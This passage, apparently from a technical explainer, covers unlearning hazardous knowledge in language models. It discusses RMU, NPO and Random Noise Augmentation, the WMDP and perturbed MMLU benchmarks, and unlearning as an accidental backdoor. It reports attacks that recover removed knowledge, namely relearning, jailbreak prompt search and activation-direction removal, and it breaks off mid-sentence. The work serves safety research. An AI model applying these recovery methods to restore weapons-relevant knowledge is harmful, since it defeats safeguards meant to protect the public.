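# Random noise injection for unlearned and edited language models: how it works and what theory guarantees

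## Unlearning, editing and the two kinds of robustness

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. Developers want this because a language model trained on much of the internet can reproduce private details or passages of copyrighted books, and may contain facts useful to someone building a biological weapon. The cleanest remedy would be to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data, but for a large model that usually costs too much. Researchers instead fine-tune the finished model, which means training it a little further with an objective that makes it worse on the unwanted material.

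Model editing makes targeted changes to a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) to replace or add particular facts. After an edit, a model might name a country's new prime minister instead of the old one. Ideally, it also does so when a user rephrases the question, and its answers about other countries stay the same. Editing supplies new answers for a handful of facts, while unlearning only has to remove the old answers, often across a whole field such as virology. The distinction is loose, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) counts editing among the methods of unlearning. Some editing methods calculate the new weights more or less directly, without a long training run.

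Unlearning and editing both tend to damage behaviour they were not meant to change. For example, an unlearned model can fail a harmless anatomy question because it contains the name of a virus. One family of remedies adds random noise to the model's training targets, its weights, its internal activations while it is in use, or the inputs of an edit. The main example for unlearning is Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), from *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). The effect of the noise depends on how unlearning has already changed the model.

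### Layers, representations and the reference model

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or word pieces), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights used in much of the research on unlearning, has about thirty layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs another of the same length, mixing in information from earlier tokens. A token's *representation* at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it there. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the model rescales these scores into probabilities for the next token.

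Layer 8 gets its information about the text only from layer 7's output. Distorting the representations at layer 7 therefore changes what every later layer computes, even if the weights of those layers stay the same. Each token's representation also depends on the tokens before it, so one out-of-place word in a question shifts the representations of all the tokens after it.

Before unlearning starts, the developer copies the model and freezes the copy's weights to make a *reference model*. During unlearning, the developer runs ordinary text through both models and penalises any difference between them. The text needs no labels because the reference model provides the target.

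### The two-part loss

Most fine-tuning methods for unlearning share one template. They use a *forget-set*, which is data standing for the knowledge to remove, and a *retain-set*, which is data standing for everything else. With θ for the weights of the model in training, Dang and colleagues write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{(x^f,y^f)}\big[\ell(y^f \mid x^f;\theta)\big] + \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x^r,y^r)}\big[\ell(y^r \mid x^r;\theta)\big].$$

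Here x^f is a text from the forget-set, x^r is a text from the retain-set, 𝔼 is the average over each set, and ℓ measures how far the model's output is from a target y. The retain target y^r normally comes from the reference model. The forget target y^f depends on the method. It may be a random vector or a refusal, and some methods instead lower the probability of the original answer.

Raising the forget weight α_f makes the model forget more of the forget-set but harms its performance on everything else, while raising the retain weight α_r keeps it closer to its old behaviour. The ratio of the weights matters more than their absolute sizes, because the usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales its steps and so cancels out a common factor. Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, by making a model forget a tenth of them with the method NPO (explained below).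 As the retain weight rose from 0 to 5, general performance improved throughout. Surprisingly, forgetting also improved until the weight reached about 2, then got worse. They measured forgetting by similarity to a model never trained on those authors, and they guess that the retain term preserves the form of a sensible answer while the forget term removes the specific facts.

The weights can't be compared across methods because the terms have different units. In the RNA experiments, the retain weight is 1,200 for methods that act on representations and between 5 and 50 in the reported settings for methods that act on output probabilities.

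### Representation misdirection: RMU and its variants

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It scrambles the model's internal state whenever hazardous text comes in. The developer picks one layer, draws a random vector u of length 1, and keeps it fixed for the whole run. Training then pushes the representation of every forget-set token at that layer towards c·u, where the number c sets the length of the target. Writing z for the representation at the chosen layer, the loss is

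$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{RMU}} = \alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_\theta^f - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_\theta^r - z_{\text{ref}}^r\rVert^2 .$$

The retain term keeps the model's representations of ordinary text close to those of the reference model. The loss does not use the model's answers. The forget term works because, as Li and colleagues found, unusually large activations in an early layer are hard for the rest of the network to process. The method also takes little compute, because it computes the loss at one layer and updates only that layer and the two before it. A typical run on Zephyr-7B uses layer 7, c = 6.5 and 500 training steps.

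The retain-set is ordinary Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues also collected retain-sets of harmless biology and computing text, but RMU worked better when the retain-set was very different from the forget-set, because similar text brought the removed knowledge back. With Wikipedia as the retain-set, nothing in the training data distinguishes dangerous virology from textbook virology, and RMU removed introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material.

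A fixed c causes trouble in deeper layers. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, ran RMU on Zephyr-7B at every layer from the third to the last, with c = 6.5 throughout. It worked up to about layer 10. From layer 11 on it did little, because forget-set representations there start out longer than c, and their length stayed where it was during training. Their fix, *Adaptive RMU*, scales the target to the text at hand and replaces c·u with

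$$\beta\,\lVert z_{\text{ref}}^f\rVert\,u,$$

so the target is always β times as long as the reference model's representation of the same text. This makes unlearning effective at most depths, though someone still has to tune β by trial. At layer 7, where plain RMU already works, Adaptive RMU forgets somewhat more and costs a little more general knowledge (55.0% against 56.8% on the MMLU test described below).

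Dang and colleagues built another variant, the *random steering vector* (RSV), for their experiments on RNA. Its target is z_ref^f + c·ε, where ε is a unit vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution. RSV therefore shifts each hazardous text's representation from its original position, whereas RMU moves them all to the same point.

### Preference-based unlearning: NPO, SimNPO and DPO

The other large family of unlearning methods works on the model's outputs. These methods developed from gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the model's error on the forget-set instead of lowering it. This undoes the learning, but the process has no natural stopping point. Each step pushes at full strength even on answers the model has already unlearned, and soon the model writes gibberish about everything. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse.

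Their remedy, *Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO), borrows from methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO treats each forget-set answer as the worse half of a pair whose better half is missing:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^f\mid x^f)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^f\mid x^f)}\right)\right].$$

Here π is the probability that a model gives to the answer, σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β (unrelated to the β of Adaptive RMU) sets how sharply the loss reacts. The loss is small once the model finds the forget-set answer much less likely than the reference model does. Let r be the model's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's. Each example then contributes the same gradient as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This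 factor is 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely.

With the common setting β = 0.1, the factor that slows the updates shrinks gradually. It is still about 0.67 after a thousandfold drop in the answer's probability, and reaches 0.002 only after a drop of thirty orders of magnitude. A 500-token passage drops that far when each token becomes 13% less likely, because the passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof covers logistic regression, a far simpler model than a language model, and assumes that the forget-set examples barely overlap.

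*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Simple NPO (SimNPO), which drops the reference model from the forget term and penalises the average log-probability per token, so that answer length matters less. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses both answers in a preference pair, with the forget-set answer as the worse one and a refusal such as "I don't know" as the better one.

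None of these forget terms protects the rest of the model, so each needs a retain term. The experiments on RNA use two, and both compare output probabilities on retain-set text with those of the reference model. One is the squared difference between the log-probabilities,

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{MSE}} = \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\log\pi_\theta(x^r)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^r)\rVert^2,$$

and the other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They do not penalise the same errors. KL divergence weights each discrepancy by the probability of the token, so it mostly concerns words that the model might actually produce. The squared difference counts an absurdly unlikely word as heavily as a likely one. Three forget terms and two retain terms give six methods, with names like NPO+KL and SimNPO+MSE. Even SimNPO depends on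 the reference model in this set-up, through its retain term, and that is where RNA adds its noise.

### WMDP, MMLU and perturbed MMLU

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions written by experts, to measure hazardous knowledge. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry). The questions cover material adjacent to truly dangerous knowledge, because a public list of questions about the dangerous knowledge would itself be a hazard. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues also tested models on 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on those as on the public set, both before and after unlearning.

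Blind guessing gets 25% right, so a thoroughly unlearned model should score close to that. A much lower score would be a bad sign, because a model can't reliably avoid the right answers unless it still contains information about them. On the biology questions, chance shifts a guesser's score by a bit more than one point in either direction.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has the same format and covers general knowledge, with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from history to mathematics. Unlearning should leave this score high. In the first tests of RMU, the method appeared to nearly solve the problem, as measured by these two tests. Zephyr-7B fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, but lost only one point on MMLU (58.1% to 57.1%).

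*Perturbed MMLU* shows what they miss. Dang and colleagues replace one randomly chosen wrong option in each MMLU question with a *forget-token*, a term typical of the forget-set. Their sample question asks what follows when a lesion compresses the facial nerve at an opening in the skull. The right answer, paralysis of the facial muscles, is unchanged, but option C is now the name of a virus. (The paper gives the term as "SARS-CoV-2" in its main text but as "SARS-CoV-19", which is not the name of any virus, in the sample.) If anything, the question should be easier, since one wrong option is now absurd, and someone who rules it out and guesses among the other three should get 33%. The original Zephyr-7B does improve slightly, from 58.4% to 59.8%. A drop on this test therefore comes from the unlearning, not from harder questions.

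Researchers still use RMU and NPO, both from 2024, and the older Zephyr-7B as common points of comparison. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) evaluate on WMDP and MMLU with Zephyr-7B, and *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) includes SimNPO among its methods.

### Retain-robustness and forget-robustness

*Retain-robustness* is how well an unlearned model keeps answering harmless general questions (*retain-queries*) when a forget-token happens to appear in them. The person asking means no harm and can only type questions to the model. Perturbed MMLU measures retain-robustness.

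*Forget-robustness* is how well the removed knowledge stays unavailable when someone tries to recover it. The usual test is *relearning*, which means briefly training the model further, sometimes on only a few forget-set texts. Other attacks search for a prompt that elicits the answer, or alter the network's internals to remove whatever unlearning added. A model can resist one kind of attack but not another. RMU did well against an automated search for jailbreak prompts. On Yi-34B, the search broke the original model in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Dang, Pham and colleagues explain that the search follows gradients, which carry almost no information once RMU has pinned the representation to a constant, because changing a word in the prompt then has little effect. An attacker who can edit the activations has a much easier time. According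 to a LessWrong post, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, RMU works mainly by adding "junk" to the network, and removing it recovers much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge.

A model can have either kind of robustness without the other. Adaptive RMU with RNA noise added during unlearning scores 56.6% on perturbed MMLU, close to the original model's 59.8% and far above the 43.3% of Adaptive RMU alone, so its retain-robustness is good. But when Dang and colleagues retrained their unlearned models on between 5 and 1,000 forget-set texts, those with RNA appeared to regain the hazardous knowledge faster than those without.

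SimNPO is the opposite case. Fan and colleagues report that it withstands relearning, including a variant of the attack that is more effective against NPO. But in experiments by Dang and colleagues, the accuracy of SimNPO models falls from 55.9% on ordinary MMLU to between 31% and 33% on the perturbed version, no better than guessing at random among the options other than the inserted virus. This example is limited because the two results come from separate experiments and SimNPO's resistance is specific to relearning. When Dang and colleagues used the original weights to find and remove the direction that unlearning had added to the activations, SimNPO+KL's score on WMDP biology rose from 26.5% to 62.2%, close to the 64.5% the model scored before unlearning.

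## Why a single forget-token disturbs an unlearned model

Developers usually check an unlearned model with two separate sets of questions, one on the removed subject and one on everything else, but many real questions belong to both. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is harmless, but Botox is botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a biological weapon.

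Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had already tested prompts that combine the two kinds of material. They started with TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and asked about an author the model should have forgotten and one it should still know in the same prompt. A model retrained without the forgotten authors makes up an answer to the first question and gets the second right. The unlearned models tended to treat both questions alike. One trained with a form of DPO refused the whole prompt. ECO, which relies on a classifier to pick out forget-set questions, let the whole prompt through and gave the correct name for both authors. Gradient ascent was much more stable, though its answers were worse to begin with.

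Perturbed MMLU originated in their second test. They inserted "SARS-CoV-2" into MMLU questions, after dropping 265 that contained "EXCEPT" or "NOT" because the virus might be a defensible answer to those. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions. The RMU version's accuracy fell by 28% (evidently percentage points, since it ended up close to guessing). A variant of RMU with latent adversarial training, which trains a model against deliberately disturbed activations, did worse than random guessing in every category they tested.

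The altered questions can be about anything. Hu and colleagues, who extended the test to a whole list of forget-tokens, print an example from abstract algebra. It asks for the degree of the field extension ℚ(√2 + √3) over ℚ:

| Option | Original question | With a forget-token |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | Mpro |
| D | 6 | 6 |

Mpro is the main protease, an enzyme that coronaviruses need to copy themselves. It has no bearing on field extensions.

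### How much accuracy the models lose

Dang and colleagues ran the test on nine unlearning methods, all applied to Zephyr-7B. They reported that accuracy fell by an average of 23.3% for representation misdirection and 43.3% for preference-based methods, relative to the original model's accuracy. These drops equal about 13 and 26 percentage points. The last column below is calculated from the accuracies they list.

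| Model | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU | Loss relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 21% |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 28% |
| RSV | 56.6 | 48.8 | 18% |
| NPO+KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 51% |
| NPO+MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 28% |
| DPO+KL | 53.7 | 40.8 | 32% |
| DPO+MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 58% |
| SimNPO+KL | 55.9 | 33.3 | 44% |
| SimNPO+MSE | 55.9 | 31.2 | 48% |

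The damage hardly shows on ordinary MMLU. DPO+MSE still scores 53.5% there, but it drops to chance when a virus name appears among the answer options.

Dang and colleagues' conclusion that representation misdirection is consistently the more robust family seems too strong. NPO+MSE does about as well as Adaptive RMU, and on another model, Mistral-7B, the order reverses, with NPO+KL scoring 31.4% on perturbed MMLU and RMU scoring 27.2%. On Llama-3-8B, RMU is ahead again, with 34.4% against 26.2%. The choice of retain term also matters a lot, but its effect depends on the method. NPO loses far more with KL than with the squared difference, while DPO loses far more with the squared difference.

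The two groups also report different results for RMU on Zephyr-7B. Thaker and colleagues found it close to guessing, whereas Dang and colleagues still measured 47.3%. Separate training runs could explain some of the gap. The inserted string could also contribute if Dang and colleagues really used the "SARS-CoV-19" in their sample prompt, because no virus has that name and it would therefore be rarer in the forget-set. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size for a given method is very uncertain.

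The harm from a forget-token does not seem to come from a general fragility to odd inputs, at least in models unlearned with RMU. Dang and colleagues tested models on questions misspelled by DeepWordBug, an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps characters. The original model scored 39.6% and the RMU model 38.2%, a gap no larger than the one on ordinary MMLU. The DPO+MSE model does look generally fragile, at 28.4%, but its 11-point gap from the original is still much smaller than the 35 points it loses to a forget-token.

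The effect may also depend on what the model has unlearned. On three other datasets, Hu and colleagues found unlearning methods relatively robust to inserted forget-set terms. Dang and colleagues ran a similar test on MUSE News, a benchmark built from BBC articles, by placing forget-set questions and answers before a harmless question. With a mild setting of RMU, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 55.0 to 51.0. The original model's score fell further, from 64.2 to 51.8. This result is only weak evidence against a large effect, because RMU had barely removed anything at that setting. Still, nearly all the evidence for large losses comes from WMDP, where the forget-set covers a broad technical field with a distinctive vocabulary.

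Unmodified questions can cause the same problem. MMLU's college biology section shares many terms with the WMDP biology papers. After RMU, Llama-3-8B scores 34.7% on this section and Mistral-7B scores 25.0%, which is chance, although both models stay near 60% on MMLU as a whole. Some of this is probably real forgetting, since the two subjects overlap. The swapped-option test avoids that ambiguity because its questions, such as finding the degree of a field extension, don't require any knowledge of virology.

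### Which tokens do the most harm

Forget-tokens differ in how much damage they cause. Dang and colleagues took two-word phrases from the WMDP forget-sets and measured how close each one was in meaning to its source document. They used Sentence-BERT to turn the phrases and documents into vectors, then calculated the cosine similarity between them. They built versions of perturbed MMLU using the ten most similar phrases, the ten least similar and some from the middle. The closer a phrase was to its document, the lower the unlearned models scored.

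Longer insertions mostly lower a model's score further, unless it is already too low to fall much. With the most similar phrases, the RMU model scores 52.7% when the phrase has two words, 48.3% with four, 44.6% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. NPO+KL starts at 25.2% and stays between 24% and 32% throughout. Dang and colleagues list no scores for the original model on these longer insertions, and a sixteen-word fragment of a virology paper might lower any model's score a little, so unlearning may not explain all of the decline.

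The strength of the unlearning also matters. Dang and colleagues kept the layer at 7 and varied c, the length of RMU's target, and β, its counterpart in Adaptive RMU. Accuracy on perturbed MMLU tended to fall as either one rose. Forget-tokens don't explain all of that fall, because Dang and colleagues had found in their earlier paper on RMU that a large c also lowers accuracy on ordinary MMLU.

A larger c also removes more of the hazardous knowledge, so a developer can't simply choose a small one. Dang and colleagues recommend unlearning at an early layer because deeper layers need a larger c.

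### Forgetting as an accidental backdoor

To explain these results, Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor attack. In an ordinary backdoor attack, someone adds examples to a model's training data that contain a trigger, such as a small yellow square on a photograph of a stop sign, and a false label. The trained model classifies normal stop signs correctly but misclassifies any sign with the square on it.

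1. The forget-set takes the place of the doctored examples. An attacker would use some function T to add a trigger to each one. In unlearning T changes nothing, because hazardous text already contains its own typical words.
2. A second function, Ω, swaps the correct target for a false one. For a forget-set text, the correct target would be the reference model's representation. RMU puts the random vector c·u in its place.
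3. The retain-set keeps its correct targets, like the clean part of a poisoned dataset.
4. Training fits both parts at once, so the model learns to produce the false target whenever the typical words of the forget-set appear.
5. Later, a harmless question happens to contain one of those words. The word acts as the trigger, and the model's internal state moves towards the false target.

In symbols, with z for a representation, training minimises

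$$\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(T(z_\theta^f)),\,\Omega(z_{\text{ref}}^f)\big)\big] + \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(z_\theta^r),\,z_{\text{ref}}^r\big)\big].$$

When T does nothing, Ω always returns c·u and ℓ is the squared distance, the formal part of this account is essentially the RMU loss in other notation. Almost any unlearning method with a forget term and a retain term fits the same template, so the fit doesn't show whether a model has learned to react to single words.

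RMU's training objective gives good reason to expect this disturbance. RMU pushes every token of a forget-set text towards c·u, including words like "the" and "of". Those words are just as common in the retain-set's Wikipedia text, where they must keep their old representations. The model can meet both objectives only by using context, and virus names are the easiest context to use. It has to pass a signal from the distinctive words to the plain words that follow. Wikipedia text rarely mentions those viruses, so hardly anything in training penalises the model for sending the same signal when a virus name appears in an algebra question.

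Thaker and colleagues describe the same shortcut, in which many unlearning methods behave like classifiers that sort prompts into "forget" and "retain". To show how well sorting alone can score on a benchmark, they wrote a filter for TOFU that removes no knowledge from the model and simply refuses whenever a forgotten author's name appears in the question or the answer. It handled at least 99.7% of the forget-set questions and all of the retain-set questions correctly.

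A small experiment in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) offers more direct evidence of triggers. The researchers made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn the Challenger space shuttle disaster, then asked it ten harmless questions that used the word "Challenger" in another sense. One of their methods, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea", though in practice the model answers with strings of "NoNoNo". That "No" appeared in six of the ten harmless answers, but in only two when the researchers wrote "challenger" in lower case. The capitalization of one word therefore affected how often the model gave its trained response to the wrong questions, much as with a backdoor.

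Other methods in the same test fit the account less well. GradDiff, which trains the model away from its original answers without teaching it new ones, produced repetitive or incoherent text with either spelling. NPO rarely produced gibberish, but in two cases its output included unrelated information about the disaster, which a trigger that suppresses knowledge should not bring up. Ten questions are too few to settle much, but the results suggest that the disturbance takes a different form under each method.

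Preference-based methods pose a more basic difficulty, because they have no vector like c·u for a trigger to point to. Dang and colleagues try to close the gap with a short calculation. Suppose small Gaussian noise v, with variance μ in every coordinate, shifts the representation of a forget-set text. To second order, the average loss on the original answer becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[\ell(z+v)\big] \approx \ell(z) + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

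where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and Tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. If the loss curves upwards around z, the added term is positive and noise raises the loss. Preference-based methods also raise the loss on forget-set answers, so Dang and colleagues conclude that they too have a noise-like effect on representations.

Noise raises the loss, but so would many other changes to a model, so a higher loss doesn't establish that noise is the cause. A measurement by Dang and colleagues gives the idea some independent support. When they added noise to forget-set representations, layer 8 reacted much less in both families of unlearned models than in the original model, as one would expect if those representations were already scrambled. The two families therefore look alike on hazardous text, but the measurement doesn't show what a single virus name does inside a harmless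 question.

The backdoor account also includes the claim that unlearning hides knowledge rather than erasing it. Perturbed MMLU can't test this claim because it measures harmless knowledge. Attackers with access to the weights can recover most of the hazardous answers, which is better evidence for it.

### Theorem 1: from a random shift to a random answer

Dang and colleagues also describe the disturbance mathematically. Take a harmless question whose representation at layer l of the unlearned model is z. Insert a forget-token, call the new representation z^per, and write ε = z^per − z for the shift. Their Assumption 1 is that ε is small and random:

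$$\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\eta I).$$

Each coordinate moves independently, by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance η. A more harmful forget-token has a larger η.

Let F(z) be the output that the remaining layers compute for the next token. The Jacobian J collects the rates at which this output responds to z. It has one row for each coordinate of the representation and one column for each coordinate of the output, with entries

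$$J_{jk} = \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial z_j}.$$

For a small shift, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$F(z+\varepsilon) \approx F(z) + J^\top\varepsilon,$$

so the change in the output is approximately Δ = Jᵀε. A linear function of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian. Its mean here is Jᵀ·0 = 0, and its covariance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top] = J^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top]\,J = J^\top(\eta I)J = \eta\,J^\top J.$$

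This is Theorem 1: Δ follows the distribution 𝒩(0, ηJᵀJ). Dang and colleagues state it as exact, but the proof drops all higher-order terms, so it holds only to first order. (Many textbooks define the Jacobian the other way round, which would make the covariance ηJJᵀ.)

Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question scores the correct option higher than its nearest rival by a margin m, and let g₁ and g₂ be the columns of J for the two scores. By the theorem, the forget-token changes the margin by a random amount with standard deviation s = √η·‖g₁ − g₂‖, so the rival overtakes the correct option with probability Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The order flips in 16% of cases if s equals the margin and in 31% if s is twice the margin. Flips are rare when the margin is much larger than s, and their probability approaches but never exceeds one half as s grows.

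The theorem includes neither the token's meaning nor the coefficient c. Dang and colleagues connect them to it by assuming that harmful tokens and large coefficients increase η. This is plausible and consistent with the experiments on phrase similarity and on c. But those experiments are equally consistent with the backdoor account, in which a larger c means a longer push towards the target, so they give no reason to prefer the random-noise account. The Jacobian also varies between questions, and Dang and colleagues don't try to predict its effect.

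### How well the Gaussian assumption holds up

The evidence for Assumption 1 is a plot of the shifts that Dang and colleagues measured at layer 7 for tokens in perturbed MMLU questions. The plot shows the shifts projected onto their first two principal components, the two directions in which the shifts vary most. For each unlearned model, the points form a roughly Gaussian cloud centred near zero.

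The assumption requires the same spread in all 4,096 coordinates of a Zephyr-7B representation, but a round cloud in two directions could occur even if the representation barely moved in the other 4,094. The share of the total variance that the two components capture would be more informative. With equal spread, they would capture about 0.05%, so a share of, say, 30% would refute the assumption.

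The centring at zero is weak evidence too, because principal component analysis usually starts by subtracting the average, which centres any data at zero. Tokens before the inserted word can't change, because their representations don't depend on later text. If the plot includes those tokens, they also pull its centre towards zero.

A comparison with the original model would also help, because the plot doesn't isolate the shift that unlearning added, which is what needs explaining. In every language model, replacing an answer option with another word shifts the representations that follow. The original Zephyr-7B presumably has a cloud of its own, and it answers the questions without trouble.

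The most serious problem is that the assumption conflicts with the backdoor account it is supposed to support. If a forget-token pushes representations towards the fixed vector c·u, the shifts should share a direction, and their average should not be zero. In their earlier paper, Dang and colleagues modelled the representations of forget-set text as c·u plus a small random error, which has mean c·u. They also found that as c grew, these representations came to point almost exactly along u. They measured this on hazardous text, and a lone virus name in an algebra question may have a weaker and less consistent effect. But the two descriptions make different predictions for RMU, which could be tested simply by projecting the shifts onto u.

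The shift may also be too large for a first-order expansion to be reliable. At the early layers where RMU operates, forget-set representations have norms below c before unlearning, so a token that triggered the full push would probably move a representation by more than its original norm.

The derivation itself is easy to repair. If the shift has mean b and covariance Σ, the same steps give

$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(J^\top b,\; J^\top\Sigma J)$$

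to first order. The new term Jᵀb is a systematic push on the answer, which repeated draws don't average away. Some of the results hint at such a push. Shifts that favour no option should, on the whole, drag a model down to guessing and no further, yet Thaker and colleagues found that RMU with adversarial training did worse than guessing in every category. The difference matters for the remedy as well, because the robustness theorem for RNA also starts from Assumption 1, with a forget-token that adds zero-mean noise and no consistent push.

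## How Random Noise Augmentation works

Dang and colleagues designed Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) on the idea that if unlearning plants something like a backdoor in a model, a defence against backdoors might repair the model. RNA changes the retain half of the loss and leaves the forget half unchanged. During unlearning, the developer adds Gaussian noise to the reference model's representation of retain-set text and trains the model being unlearned to match the noisy version.

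Random Noise Augmentation takes a few lines of code and raises Adaptive RMU's score on perturbed MMLU by 13 points. It is much less clear why it helps, because the noise averages to zero and the model in training never receives a perturbed input. At first sight, the model has nothing to learn from the noise.

### One training step

In the main experiments on Zephyr-7B, the noise enters at layer 7. A single step goes like this:

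1. The developer takes a batch of forget-set text and a batch of retain-set text.
2. The model in training processes the forget-set text, which gives the usual forget loss.
3. The frozen reference model processes the retain-set text up to layer 7, which gives the representation z_ref.
4. The algorithm draws a noise vector δ ~ 𝒩(0, νI) and adds it to z_ref. Each coordinate moves independently, with variance ν.
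5. For RMU and its variants, z_ref + δ is now the retain target. For NPO, SimNPO and DPO, the reference model's remaining layers turn z_ref + δ into output probabilities, and those are the target.
6. The model in training processes the same retain-set text without any noise, and the retain loss measures its distance from the target.
7. The optimiser updates the weights using the weighted sum of the two losses.

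For RMU, the loss becomes

$$\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_\theta^f - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_\theta^r - (z_{\text{ref}}^r+\delta)\rVert^2 .$$

RNA draws a new δ each time. If δ stayed fixed, the model would learn to shift all its retain-set representations by δ. RMU's random vector u does stay fixed, so the model can learn to produce it.

Training runs for 500 steps and updates only layers 5 to 7, as in plain RMU. The developer then discards the reference model and the noise, so the finished model runs at its normal speed and gives the same answer to a given prompt each time if the user samples without randomness.

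Adding the noise takes almost no extra computation. Unlearning with these retain terms already requires running the reference model on the retain-set text, and RNA adds 4,096 random numbers per token to a computation that takes roughly three billion operations to get through the first seven layers. Choosing ν takes much more computation, because Dang and colleagues use a grid search, which means unlearning and testing the model again for every candidate value. They list this as a limitation.

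### The blurred boundary

Dang and colleagues explain the benefit using the backdoor account, in which an unlearned model separates text that contains forget-tokens from text that doesn't. A single virus name can put a harmless question on the wrong side of this boundary. Adding noise to the retain-set representations is supposed to blur the boundary, so that a forget-token triggers the forgetting behaviour less reliably.

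RNA adds noise to the targets, whereas that explanation would be natural if the model in training received the noisy representations as inputs. The model would then be trained on retain-set examples scattered over a wider region, some of them close to the boundary, and would learn to treat them all as ordinary text. But RNA leaves the model's own representations where they were, and the retain-set still contains hardly any virus names.

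The calculations in the rest of this section show how the algorithm affects the loss. They don't come from the paper, although the first ones follow directly from the algorithm as written.

### RMU's average target stays the same

Write z for the representation in the model being trained and d for its number of coordinates. For one retain-set token, the squared distance to the noisy target expands to

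$$\lVert z-z_{\text{ref}}-\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert z-z_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 - 2\,\delta^\top(z-z_{\text{ref}}) + \lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

The current draw of δ is independent of z, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to νd, because each of the d coordinates contributes ν. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\lVert z-(z_{\text{ref}}+\delta)\rVert^2 = \lVert z-z_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 + \nu d .$$

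The extra term νd doesn't depend on the weights, so RNA changes neither the weights that minimize RMU's loss nor the loss's average gradient. If the noise were independent for every token and the batch infinitely large, RMU would follow the same training path with or without RNA.

Real batches are finite, so the gradient does become more random. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the trainable weights. The gradient for one token is

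$$2\,G^\top(z-z_{\text{ref}}) - 2\,G^\top\delta ,$$

and the second part has mean zero and covariance 4νGᵀG. At the very first step the two models are identical, so plain RMU has no retain gradient at all, and with RNA the retain gradient is pure noise. Unlike the ordinary randomness that comes from picking different texts, this noise also doesn't fade as the model gets closer to its clean target.

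A toy case shows how little of the noise ends up in what the model learns. Suppose gradient descent with step size γ pulls a single number w towards w* + δ, where δ is zero-mean noise with variance ν, drawn anew at each step. Because the next draw is unpredictable, the best value for w is the average target, w*. In the long run, w varies around w* with variance γν/(1 − γ), which is about 1% of the noise variance when γ = 0.01.

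This is a problem for the blurred-boundary explanation, at least for RMU, because the target is no blurrier than before when averaged over draws. Any benefit has to come from the side effects of a noisier gradient.

### How large the noise is

Noise that is small in each coordinate still adds up to a long vector when there are thousands of dimensions. The typical length of δ is √(νd), and individual draws vary little. At Zephyr-7B's width of 4,096 and ν = 0.03, the length is 11.1, give or take about 0.12. That is longer than the forget target, the vector RMU uses to scramble hazardous text, which has length 6.5 in the usual setting.

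All this assumes that ν is a variance, as the notation 𝒩(0, νI) implies. In code, it's easy to draw standard normal numbers and multiply them by ν, which would make ν the standard deviation. The length would then be ν√d, or 1.9. The best values of ν in the experiments run from 0.003 to 0.09, which gives these noise lengths at width 4,096:

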